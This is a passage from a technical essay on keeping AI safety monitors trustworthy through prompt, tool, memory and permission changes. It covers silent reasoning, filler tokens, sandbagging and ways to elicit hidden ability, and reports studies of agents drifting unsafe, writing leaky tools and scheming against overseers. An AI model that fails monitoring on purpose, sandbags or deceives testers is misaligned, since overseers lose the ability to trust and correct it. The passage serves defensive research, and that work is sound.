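Ward and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound on hidden reasoning. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so the test conditions may have hurt their performance, and better prompts might improve it. The tests also allowed no reasoning tokens, whereas a model might learn to conceal reasoning inside an answer that looks innocent. They also didn't include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, which can go over a problem repeatedly before answering, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*. A small monitor built in the same way would need its own measurement.

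Three minutes, in the researchers' view, might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to plan a long campaign or collude with other copies. That is less comforting for monitors than for agents, because a monitor can betray its users with one decision. A trusted monitor is usually weaker than GPT-5.5, though. If it performs like a leading model from two years earlier, the trend gives a horizon of

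3 × 2^(−730/373) ≈ 0.77 minutes

or about 46 seconds. The confidence interval for the doubling time stretches this from 9 seconds to 87. Nine seconds looks too short to plan a deliberate miss, while 87 is harder to dismiss. The horizon also says nothing about a monitor that already has a habit of passing certain attacks, since a habit needs no planning. Only the disposition claim covers that case.

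The layout of a prompt can increase how much a model works out without writing it down. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made 13 models answer immediately, with meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, inserted before the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it gave no information about any of them. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on the arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler into its answers themselves, so selection effects may have distorted that figure. Several models, including GLM-5, showed no significant gain.

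In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products it handled correctly from 33.5% to 44.5%, without making its other answers worse. The model was following a second rule during its main task without writing out its reasoning, which at least loosely resembles a monitor scoring honestly except when one account is involved. But filler did not help significantly with more complicated rules.

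A monitor's prompt can contain filler by accident. The company might require the monitor to fill in a standard header before each score, or might repeat the transcript so that the monitor doesn't lose track of it. In an earlier experiment, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition maths from 45% to 51%, and repetition also helped. The effect is hard to predict from the text. Baherwani and colleagues found that the types of filler that did Qwen3-235B the most harm in a prompt without examples helped it the most when the prompt included five or ten examples.

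These results shouldn't be given too much weight, because the tasks were artificial and the gains were small compared with those from written reasoning. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* argues that filler lets a model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence, and deciding to betray someone seems to take several sequential steps. A company with access to the weights may also be able to inspect the hidden computation, since *Reading Between the Dots* describes two open models in which researchers could trace it through the filler. A sensible precaution still takes little effort. When testers check whether a monitor is too weak to deceive, they should use its exact template, then repeat the test with some extra fixed text before the score.

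### Letting the monitor reason for longer

Adding one sentence to the prompt can make a monitor reason before answering. The company should still treat this as a change to the reasoning budget and test it separately, because it affects the incapability claim far more than ordinary rewording does.

Letting a monitor reason usually improves detection. Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B ranked attacks much better when Martin and Roger let it reason, and Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B missed far less misbehaviour than the ordinary version. But these results don't show how reasoning affects detection when a company can flag only 1% of harmless actions.

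Chegini and colleagues tested this case by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B to recognise unsafe text and evaluating it on nine safety benchmarks. With reasoning and the default threshold, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe ones. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the same false alarm rate.

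This happens because reasoning can make the model too confident in its mistakes. In one example, the model first gave a harmless text a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised that to 99% as it reasoned. When many harmless texts score as high as real attacks, no threshold can separate the two. This was a small model from 2024, and newer ones may be better at staying uncertain. The result is still a reason for a company to test a longer reasoning budget at its own alert rate rather than by overall accuracy. Combining the scores from both modes kept the strengths of each, so a company could run the monitor on each transcript once in each mode if it can afford to.

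A larger budget also gives the monitor more room to plan. Ward and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5's silent reasoning is equivalent to about 1,500 tokens of written reasoning by o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. Very roughly, a budget of 10,000 tokens allows several times as much reasoning as even a leading model can do silently, and the difference is greater for a weak monitor. Evidence that a monitor can't plan when it has to answer immediately doesn't show that it can't plan with a larger budget. Testers have to repeat the test in which they instruct it to deceive, giving it the full new budget. A budget cut is easier to approve because the incapability claim still holds, although the monitor needs new detection tests.

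If the monitor still can't deceive its testers with 10,000 tokens to think in, the incapability claim holds and reading its reasoning is optional. If it can, the company may fall back on the weaker claim that the monitor can't plan a betrayal without writing it down, but this protects against betrayal only if someone reads the monitor's reasoning.

A monitor that fails on purpose gives a low score, so its reasoning for that failure will be among the 9,900 transcripts that pass each day, not in the alerts that engineers already open. At 2,000 tokens of reasoning each, that is about 20 million tokens a day. A small random sample would almost certainly miss a single deliberate failure, so in practice a second model has to read all the reasoning and look for signs that the monitor was thinking about its own situation instead of the transcript. The second model needs its own qualification, as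 well as access to the full reasoning, which some suppliers replace with a summary.

Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence, too. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra is far better than OpenAI's earlier models at altering its visible reasoning when told to. Older and weaker monitors are presumably worse at this, which is another reason to keep them. A company that can't have anyone read the reasoning should limit the reasoning budget to what its ability tests have covered.

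### Which prompt edits need which tests

The configuration record calls for new detection evidence after any edit to the system prompt, but a corrected typo needs less than a rewrite. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as small changes that a reliable judge should withstand, but treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs testing from the start. The table applies this distinction to monitors and orders edits from mildest to most serious. The retests it lists are judgement calls and assume that the reasoning budget stays the same.

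| Prompt edit | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Corrected typo or new line break | Rerun the labelled actions; scores should differ no more than between two runs of the old prompt |
| Synonyms or rephrased sentences | The same, plus a day of ordinary traffic to reset the threshold |
| Reordered rules, new output scale or request for quoted evidence | Full detection tests at a new threshold, with a separate catch rate for each kind of attack |
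| New examples of harmful and harmless actions | The same, including attacks unlike the examples, plus brief disposition tests |
| Details of the company's systems and procedures | Full detection tests, plus ability and disposition tests with the new details in the prompt |
| Automatically optimised prompt | New tests for all three claims, on labelled actions that the optimiser never used |

The order reflects how much an edit could change the monitor's task or knowledge, not the edit's length. Inserting a missing "not", for example, may reverse a rule. Even reordering a rubric may affect the monitor, since *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the order of the rubric, the labels for the scores and the choice of reference answer shift a judge's scores. As with a host's silent changes, the company should compare each new prompt with the qualified one, not just with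 the previous one.

Examples belong fairly high in the table because they can affect the monitor's disposition as well as its ability to detect attacks. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how harmful answers in a prompt can make some models misbehave on unrelated questions, much as fine-tuning on such answers can. This happens when the prompt presents the answers as behaviour to continue, but not when it presents them as evidence to consult. A monitor's prompt normally presents attacks as evidence, so the risk would come from a template that presents past cases as the monitor's own earlier replies, particularly if some of those replies wrongly passed an attack.

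Adding details about the company's systems to the prompt is riskier than adding examples, because the monitor learns about its own position from them. It may also be able to recognize when it is being tested, for instance if the live prompt names a real server and the test prompt doesn't. Instructions that reach the monitor through tools or memory carry the same risks, and engineers may not have reviewed them.

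An automatically optimised prompt comes last because the process that produces it resembles training, even though the weights never change. Software tries hundreds of wordings on labelled actions and keeps whichever scores best. The winning text may contain phrases no engineer would have written, and reading it may not reveal why it works. It may also have picked up quirks of those labelled actions, so the company needs to test it on fresh ones. The search could also find wording that brings out abilities the original testers never saw. The company can still restore the old prompt, but until it has repeated the ability tests, it should treat the optimised monitor much as it would a fine-tuned one.

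## Adding tools, memory or an agent scaffold

So far, the company's monitor has read one transcript and returned one score. An engineer who is still getting false alarms about backups may decide that the monitor needs more information. The transcript shows a script copying files to another machine, but not whether the company owns that machine. A monitor with a search tool could find that in a settings file.

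The company could then let the monitor run code, remember earlier cases, call other models, and finally stop or rewrite an action. The weights stay the same, but by the last step the monitor is an agent, and most of the old evidence is about a much simpler system.

### Search and code execution

Search tools can help a monitor a lot. When OpenAI gave its automatic code reviewer access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, the reviewer found more real problems and a larger share of its complaints were correct. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) also reports that context from the whole repository worked significantly better than the changed lines alone. That reviewer is part of the same Codex model that writes the code, so a small trusted monitor may gain less.

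Tools expose a monitor to text written by others, some of whom may want to influence its verdict. With search, for example, the monitor also reads files by employees, outside contributors and the coding agent. Anthropic limits this exposure in the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, where a separate model checks the agent's actions. According to The Decoder, the checker doesn't see the results of tool calls, so that nobody can manipulate it through a file or web page. This also deprives the checker of context, which a search tool is supposed to provide.

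A codebase may also contain the monitor's own prompt, its alert threshold and the schedule for human review. Like company details added to a prompt, these files could help the monitor fail on purpose, so the incapability claim needs new evidence after adding even a search tool that looks harmless. Excluding these files from the search index is much easier than finding out what the monitor would do with them.

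The detection claim also needs new evidence, and the company's stored transcripts are no longer enough. Each labelled action now needs a copy of the codebase from when the action was taken, or the monitor will search files that don't match the case. Disposition tests need a convincing codebase too, since an obviously fake one could show the monitor that it is being tested.

Code execution lets the monitor check things it previously had to guess. It can run the rewritten database query and see whether the program tries to contact an outside address. But it also means that the coding agent's programs run on the monitor's machine and that the monitor reads their output.

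*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents' solutions to coding tasks passed in the agent's workspace but failed in a clean copy, because they depended on changes outside the submitted work. A monitor that tests code in the agent's workspace could wrongly accept such solutions, so it should use a fresh copy. Running code can also create, change and delete files, so a monitor with code execution has write access unless the company prevents this, even if nobody meant to grant it. All three claims need new evidence, and the ability tests should include what the monitor could do by running its own programs.

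### How much the scaffold changes the score

Agent benchmarks give some idea of how much a scaffold can add to a fixed model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published cases, including results from the 2025 Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares public submissions to a coding benchmark from 2023 to 2025. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models under three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks. Dan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three models on coding tasks.

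| Study | Benchmark | Fixed model | Effect of changing the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, from the 2025 leaderboard | SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% to 68% |
| Liu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Models with two or more scaffolds | Median range 15.6 points, largest 29.8 |
| Starace | GAIA, Level 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 points |
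| Dan and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Inkling | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points |

Some of the large figures need qualifying. Zhang and colleagues were arguing that scaffolds matter, so they had reason to pick striking cases. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the scaffold's effect from that of its builders' effort, and even repeat submissions with the same model and scaffold had a median range of 5.4 points. Starace's experiment was better controlled, but the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two. The 28-point gap also excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points.

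The figures in the last row are small because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks under every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, varied most.

Starace's results don't support the assumption that weak models gain little from a scaffold. On the easier tasks, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, at 23 points. On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap once the spoiled attempts were removed, which contradicted Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

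Suppose the monitor succeeds in 10% of deception trials without a scaffold, and the company's limit is 20%. A scaffold that added 15 points would put it over the limit. Benchmark points don't convert directly into points on a deception test, so the company has to rerun the test with the tools attached. These studies also mostly compare one scaffold with another, and the company's change from no tools to some could easily have a larger effect.

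Adding tools to a monitor can weaken the detection claim. In one case that Zhang and colleagues list, the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

The evidence on disposition is somewhat more reassuring. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models answering directly and through three scaffolds. According to Starace's summary, scaffolding had small effects on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. However, the study used standard safety benchmarks, and a model could do well on them and still be disposed to let a particular attack through.

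### Memory and drift

Suppose the monitor can now keep notes between cases. Once it has recorded that the backup account copies the same folders every night, it raises fewer false alarms. It may also catch a thief who takes one file a day, a pattern that no single transcript would reveal.

But a monitor that can't plan a deception within one case might do it over many, by writing down what it notices about its overseers. Text from a case can also influence verdicts long after that case is closed. The company needs new evidence for all three claims, and that evidence goes out of date as the notes accumulate, because the monitor's behavior can change even if nobody has released a new version.

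Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, measured this kind of drift. They gave agents a memory of harmless tasks the agents had completed, without changing their weights. On a test of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the content of the memories caused the increase. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe.

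Most of the memories recorded how to complete tasks, which seems to have made the agents more likely to act when they should have refused. Memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. A monitor might similarly become more likely to let things through. If 99% of its cases end without an alert, nearly all its memories will be of letting things through. None of these studies tested a monitor, but the company should check whether its monitor's catch rate falls as the memory fills.

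One check after a week of use won't be enough. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, safety fell early and didn't recover. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent whose safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The company should keep dated copies of the monitor's memory and run its tests on recent ones.

Some agents can also rewrite their own instructions and tools. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that had done this in response to feedback with unchanged copies. The changed assistants completed 47% of later tasks, compared with 36% for the copies, but failed 44% of the safety tests, while the copies passed them all. The researchers had searched for safety tests on which the two would differ, so these safety results don't show how often such failures happen. Across every test that the search tried, the failure rates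 were 32% for the changed assistants and 24% for the copies.

Assistants that wrote their own tools did worst, failing 56% of the selected tests. One wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. Das and colleagues found that reading an assistant's reasoning was less effective at catching such failures, because the reasoning can look harmless while the fault is in the tool. A company that lets its monitor write tools would therefore have to review those tools as code.

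*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats every update an agent makes to itself as a change that needs safety evidence before the agent adopts it. A company could do this by holding a monitor's new notes in a queue until someone has checked them. Changes that would otherwise build up as drift would then have dates and version numbers, like any other change to the monitor.

### Scoring edits to an agent's files

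There may be far too many of these edits for people to read. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, propose a way to score them automatically. Their test used skill files, which are text files that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task:

1. An embedding model turns the old and new versions of a file into lists of 4,096 numbers, called vectors, that represent what the text is about. The method scales each vector to length one.
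2. It subtracts the old vector from the new one and scales the difference, *d*, to length one.
3. It calculates a score, *w* · *d* + *b*, in which *w* is a direction that stands for some trait and *b* is a constant. Both come from a regression on edits that people or a model have already labelled from −1 to 1.

They validated only one trait, a tendency to seek sensitive data. They edited 63 public skills from a single collection to clearly strengthen or weaken this tendency, which produced 68 pairs of files. When they left out one pair at a time and predicted it from the rest, the method got the direction of the change right for 91.2% of pairs, compared with 63.2% for keyword rules. When they simply asked GPT-5.4, it got all 68 right.

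The method is fast and always gives the same edit the same score, but Leshin and colleagues accept that a language model may be better when a lot depends on the answer. A company deciding whether to keep trusting its monitor is in that position. The six errors also tended to be on milder edits, which is a problem because memory drift consists largely of mild edits.

Nobody has validated the method for a trait such as willingness to overlook theft, and the edits in the test were artificial and fairly obvious. A new file has no earlier version to compare it with, so a person has to review it. The method also doesn't protect against someone who hides a file or supplies a fake one.

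### Several models working as one monitor

The company might next divide the monitoring among several models. One helper could read the agent's reasoning, another could search the codebase and a third could check where data is going, while a coordinator turns their reports into a score. Together they can examine far more than one small model can. But the coordinator depends on the helpers' summaries, any of which could leave out a crucial line.

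The company needs evidence for the incapability and disposition claims about each helper model. If it uses a strong model to search the codebase because the small one can't navigate it, it has to trust the strong model as well. It also has to test the models together, because several models that are each too weak to deceive anyone might be able to do so by dividing the work.

Dividing the work may also make each model less careful. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In the main experiments, one project manager divided a software task among eight coders, all running on the same model. The researchers compared this team with a single agent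 doing the whole task, and repeated the comparison with five Claude models.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the catch rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. With Claude Opus 4.1, the difference was about 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results on its own, or in a team on one task, are therefore a poor guide to how it will do in a team on another task.

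Another model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. The coders tended to stay within their assigned parts, even when they noticed problems that a single agent would have dealt with. Averaged over the five models, the single agent led by 24 points, or by 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

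Group chats and peer review among the agents didn't reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to write a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe. The document alone hardly affected how often agents tested the program, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it worked by making the agents more cautious.

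These agents were all Claude models building software under conflicting goals, so a team of monitors might behave differently. But it could plausibly have the same gap. For example, one helper might see the agent open a password file while another sees it connect to an outside address. Both actions are normal for the task, and neither helper has the job of considering them together.

A company that uses helper models should give one model the full transcript and responsibility for the verdict. This model needs the authority to raise an alert, but not a safety lead's power to change files. The detection tests should include attacks whose evidence is split between helpers. The old test set probably doesn't contain such attacks, because one model used to read everything.

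### The power to block or edit

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of a monitor that can block actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who had to approve every command eventually stopped paying attention. In auto mode, a classifier instead checks actions and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Backslash Security reports that, by Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions and misses 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

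At that rate, the classifier would block 4,000 of every million harmless actions. Most of these blocks would only cause delays, but some could do damage, for example by stopping a database migration halfway. The Decoder reports that Anthropic limits this by having the system go back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

Letting a monitor rewrite suspicious code is a bigger step, because it moves the monitor from IEC 61508's class T2, for tools that can only miss errors, to T3, for tools that can cause them. Suppose a monitor reads a million actions, ten of which are attacks, and catches eight (the numbers are invented). Without write access, its mistakes let two attacks through. If it also rewrites the 10,000 most suspicious actions and introduces a fault into one in every 200, it adds 50 faults to the company's software. The detection claim doesn't cover those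 faults, because catch rates and false alarm rates measure only what the monitor flags. The company would have to test the edits as it tests any programmer's work.

Write access matters even more if the monitor might fail on purpose. A monitor that only returns scores can do serious harm only by overlooking an attack from the coding agent. With write access, it can do harm on its own by putting a flaw into the code or altering the logs that would expose it. If it can edit its own prompt or memory, it can also change the configuration that the company tested.

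The ability tests from before the change don't cover any of this. Testers would have to instruct the monitor to hide a flaw in its edits and see whether reviewers find it. In daily use, someone would also have to check the edits, although the company wanted the monitor to do the checking. It would usually be better for the monitor to suggest a correction and for an engineer to apply it. The engineer still has to read each suggestion carefully, because applying suggestions unread would in effect give the monitor write access.

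### Testing the whole monitor or its parts

Benchmark evidence suggests that testing the model, the search tool and the memory separately and then combining the results doesn't work well. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well rankings from 22 agent benchmarks would hold up under new test conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised those model scores by no more than about 0.10, because the main problem was that the benchmarks used so few scaffolds.

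The parts also affect each other. Liu and colleagues found pairs of scaffolds whose ranking reversed when the model changed, so a scaffold that improved the company's last monitor may make the next one worse. The three claims are about the assembled monitor, so the company should test them on it.

Separate tests are still useful. A search tool is ordinary code, so engineers can easily check that it returns the right files and respects its permissions. If they replace it with a faster one that returns identical results for a large set of stored searches, the model receives the same text as before and most of the old evidence still applies, as long as the time limits haven't changed. If the results differ, the company has to test the whole monitor again.

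Limiting the monitor's permissions can save more work than separate tests, provided ordinary software enforces the limits. An instruction in the prompt isn't enough, because the monitor could ignore it.

| Limit | What the company no longer has to test |
|---|---|
| No access to the monitor's prompt, threshold or review schedule | Whether the monitor could use these files to deceive its overseers |
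| Read-only access to files | Whether the monitor could damage them |
| Code runs in a fresh copy without network access | What that code could do to live systems or send outside |
| Memory cleared after every case | Drift between releases |
| Alerts only, with no power to block or edit | Harm from wrong blocks and faulty edits |

The company still has to test that the limits work, and it needs new detection tests even if they do. Restricting a monitor's permissions limits the damage it can cause directly, but doesn't ensure that it reports what it sees. A monitor with no permissions can still give a theft a score of 4. Anthropic makes a related argument about agents, that access limits should cap the damage because any probabilistic check will miss something.

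People also tend to loosen strict limits over time. OpenAI found that frustrated users of its coding agent switched the restrictions off or wrote broad exceptions, such as allowing every command that begins with "python". An engineer whose monitor can't open a file it needs will be tempted to do the same. The company should therefore treat any permission broader than the one in the configuration record as a new tool.

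## When better elicitation shows the same model can do more

Suppose the company leaves its monitor unchanged for a year, so the weights, prompt, tools and permissions still match the configuration record. Then researchers publish a new way to get models to show what they can do. When the company's testers try it on a copy of the monitor, they learn that the same model can deceive them far more often than it did at qualification.

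Learning that a monitor can do more than earlier tests showed is most like finding a defect in an approved version of an ordinary tool. If engineers find that a compiler mishandles a certain kind of loop, it has done so since its release, and they have to check the programs they have already shipped as well as the ones they are writing. A monitor that turns out to be good at deception also had that ability all along, so the company has to think about the actions the monitor has already approved. But the monitor may never have used its ability, whereas the compiler gets the loop wrong every time.

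The catch rate still stands, but the incapability claim is now in doubt.

### Leaving room for what the tests missed

No set of tests finds everything a model can do, so a company should add an allowance to the monitor's score before comparing it with the limit. The incapability claim then holds as long as

*M* + *g* < *L*

Here *M* is the monitor's best score on an ability test, *g* is the allowance for ability the testers' methods missed, and *L* is the score at which the company would stop calling the monitor too weak to deceive. In an invented example, the scale runs from 0 to 100, with *L* = 60 and *g* = 10. A monitor that scores 40 passes because 40 + 10 = 50, which is below 60. If a new method gets a score of 55 from the same monitor, the sum is 65 and the claim that it is too weak to deceive fails, even though 55 is still below the limit.

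The allowance *g* is an extrapolation from the test score to the model's maximum performance. It comes from an assumption that Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) call sufficient elicitation in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. To argue that a model can't scheme, a developer must either elicit performance close to that maximum or know how to extrapolate to it.

A jump from 40 to 55 is a reason to raise the allowance, *g*, unless the testers can show that the new method misses little. The jump was 15 points and the allowance was only 10, so they had underestimated how much they were missing. Somebody will probably suggest cutting *g* instead, on the grounds that the new method has found what the allowance was meant to cover. With *g* = 4 the sum would be 59, and the monitor would pass again. If the testers used the same allowance for the company's other monitors,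 those monitors need rechecking too. A rise to 45 would have been much less worrying, since it would fall within the allowance and the monitor would still pass with *g* unchanged.

Sampling error needs a separate margin. If a monitor succeeds in 40 of 100 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from 30% to 50%, and that uncertainty is enough to use up the whole allowance. With 400 successes in 1,000 trials, the range shrinks to about 37% to 43%.

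### What each method recovers

To measure how much hidden ability an elicitation method recovers, researchers need a model whose full ability they already know. They usually take a capable model and make it sandbag, or underperform on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard way to do this. Its models did well on a task if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. A good elicitation method raises the model's score without the password to the level it reaches with the password.

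Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, did this very efficiently. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often closed most of the gap. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, much of the ability stayed hidden no matter how many were used.

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognise excellent work, not examples of it. The model writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This also recovered most of the gap in many cases. But training can't strengthen good answers the model never produces. *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* (Roger, 2025) describes a model that started out writing random tokens and never improved.

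Later work suggests these early results were optimistic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team of testers five models and asked which ones were sandbagging. The testers classified only one correctly when they couldn't train the models, and two when they could. Better prompts misled them because one sandbagging model improved less than some honest ones. Fine-tuning on one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but the testers ran out of time to try it on one of them during the game.

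*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can fail to bring out an ability in models that researchers have trained to resist it, but fine-tuning on examples still recovers the ability. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden knowledge is too easy to elicit from most earlier test models, and introduced a test model that makes this harder.

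Some released models also withhold knowledge, even though no researcher set them up to do so. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones, so they evidently had the knowledge. They gave more facts when the prompt included 16 truthful answers to other questions, when they were fine-tuned on honest answers about unrelated topics, and when testers used prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the answer and letting the model continue. No method removed every false answer.

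Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recorded these numbers while a model was answering honestly and while it was sandbagging. The average difference gave them a direction, *v*. They then changed the activations *h* of the sandbagging model to

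*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*\**v*

The edit replaces however much of *v* is present with *t*\*, the amount found in the honest state. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94% to 101% of the gap without changing any weights.

Earlier attempts to steer activations had mostly failed, and Le and colleagues think they know why. In one small Qwen model, the amount of *v* was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was honest. The ability returned only once the amount had moved about 61% of the way from the locked value to the honest one. Setting it to zero moves it only 29% of the way, and closed about a quarter of the gap.

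*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) reports that the same edit can work at a single layer, if it comes after the last layer that adds to the sandbagging signal and before the model's answer is determined. The edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. In both studies, such edits failed on models with a lock that rewrites their whole internal state at many layers.

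For a company testing a real monitor, the main difficulty is getting the honest recordings, because the testers need a situation in which they know the monitor is doing its best. They also can't take the direction from a copy they have locked themselves, because Le and colleagues found that sandbagging from a prompt and sandbagging from fine-tuning have almost unrelated directions.

### Switching off attention heads

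*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) compares several of these methods on the same models. The researchers studied attention heads, the many small components that carry information between tokens. They gave four models the same 400 questions twice, once asking for correct answers and once with a prompt that rewarded wrong ones. They treated heads as linked when their outputs rose and fell together, then sorted the heads into groups. In all four models, sandbagging weakened the links within groups.

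The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This raised the sandbagging models' scores and lowered honest scores by at most 1.25 points. In a second version, they trained a small adjustment to each of those heads on a few correct answers and left the rest of the model frozen. The table shows the percentage of questions the sandbagging models answered correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores for noise and all kinds of training are averages over five runs.

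| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 27.3 | 47.3 | 16.5 |
| Prefilled answer | 30.8 | 67.8 | 42.3 | 27.8 |
| Prefilled answer, heads off | 36.8 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 31.8 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 15.6 | 73.0 | 51.3 | 20.0 |
| Five examples, heads off | 19.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 47.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 33.0 | 56.5 | 45.9 | 40.7 |
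| Fine-tuning an adapter | 64.9 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 74.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.1 | 63.6 | 62.4 | Not reported |
| Training the selected heads | 71.4 | 70.3 | 63.7 | 76.8 |

No method was best in every case. Adding five examples to the prompt raised Qwen's score by almost 46 points but lowered Mistral's by almost 9. Scores from five runs of full fine-tuning on Qwen had a standard deviation of 19 points, compared with about 1 for training the selected heads, so a company that fine-tunes its monitor only once could get a badly misleading result.

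The ranking changed again on a password-locked Mistral model. The model answered 17.8% of questions correctly after full fine-tuning, 21.5% with an adapter, 51.4% with five examples in the prompt, and 51.6% after training the selected heads. Greenblatt and colleagues had found fine-tuning very effective on locked models, but they used different models and training settings. The safest course is to try every method the company can afford and use the highest score as *M*.

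### Estimating the allowance

The table also suggests roughly how large *g* has to be. If testers had used only prefilling and examples in the prompt, and kept the better score, the other methods would have added from 3.5 points for Qwen to 49 for Llama. If they had also tried noise and fine-tuning, the new method would have added only 1.3 to 3.5 points. An allowance of 10 points would have been ample in the second case, but far too small in the first for three of the four models.

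These figures come from models told to fail a general-knowledge test, so they may not carry over to deception. The company can get a more relevant figure by fine-tuning a copy of its own monitor to do badly on the deception test unless the prompt contains a password, then giving the copy to testers who don't know the password. If the copy scores 40 with the password and the testers get it to 33 without it, they missed 7 points. That figure is probably too low, because poor performance added by a little fine-tuning may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model has developed on its own. The exercise also can't reveal an ability that nobody has found yet.

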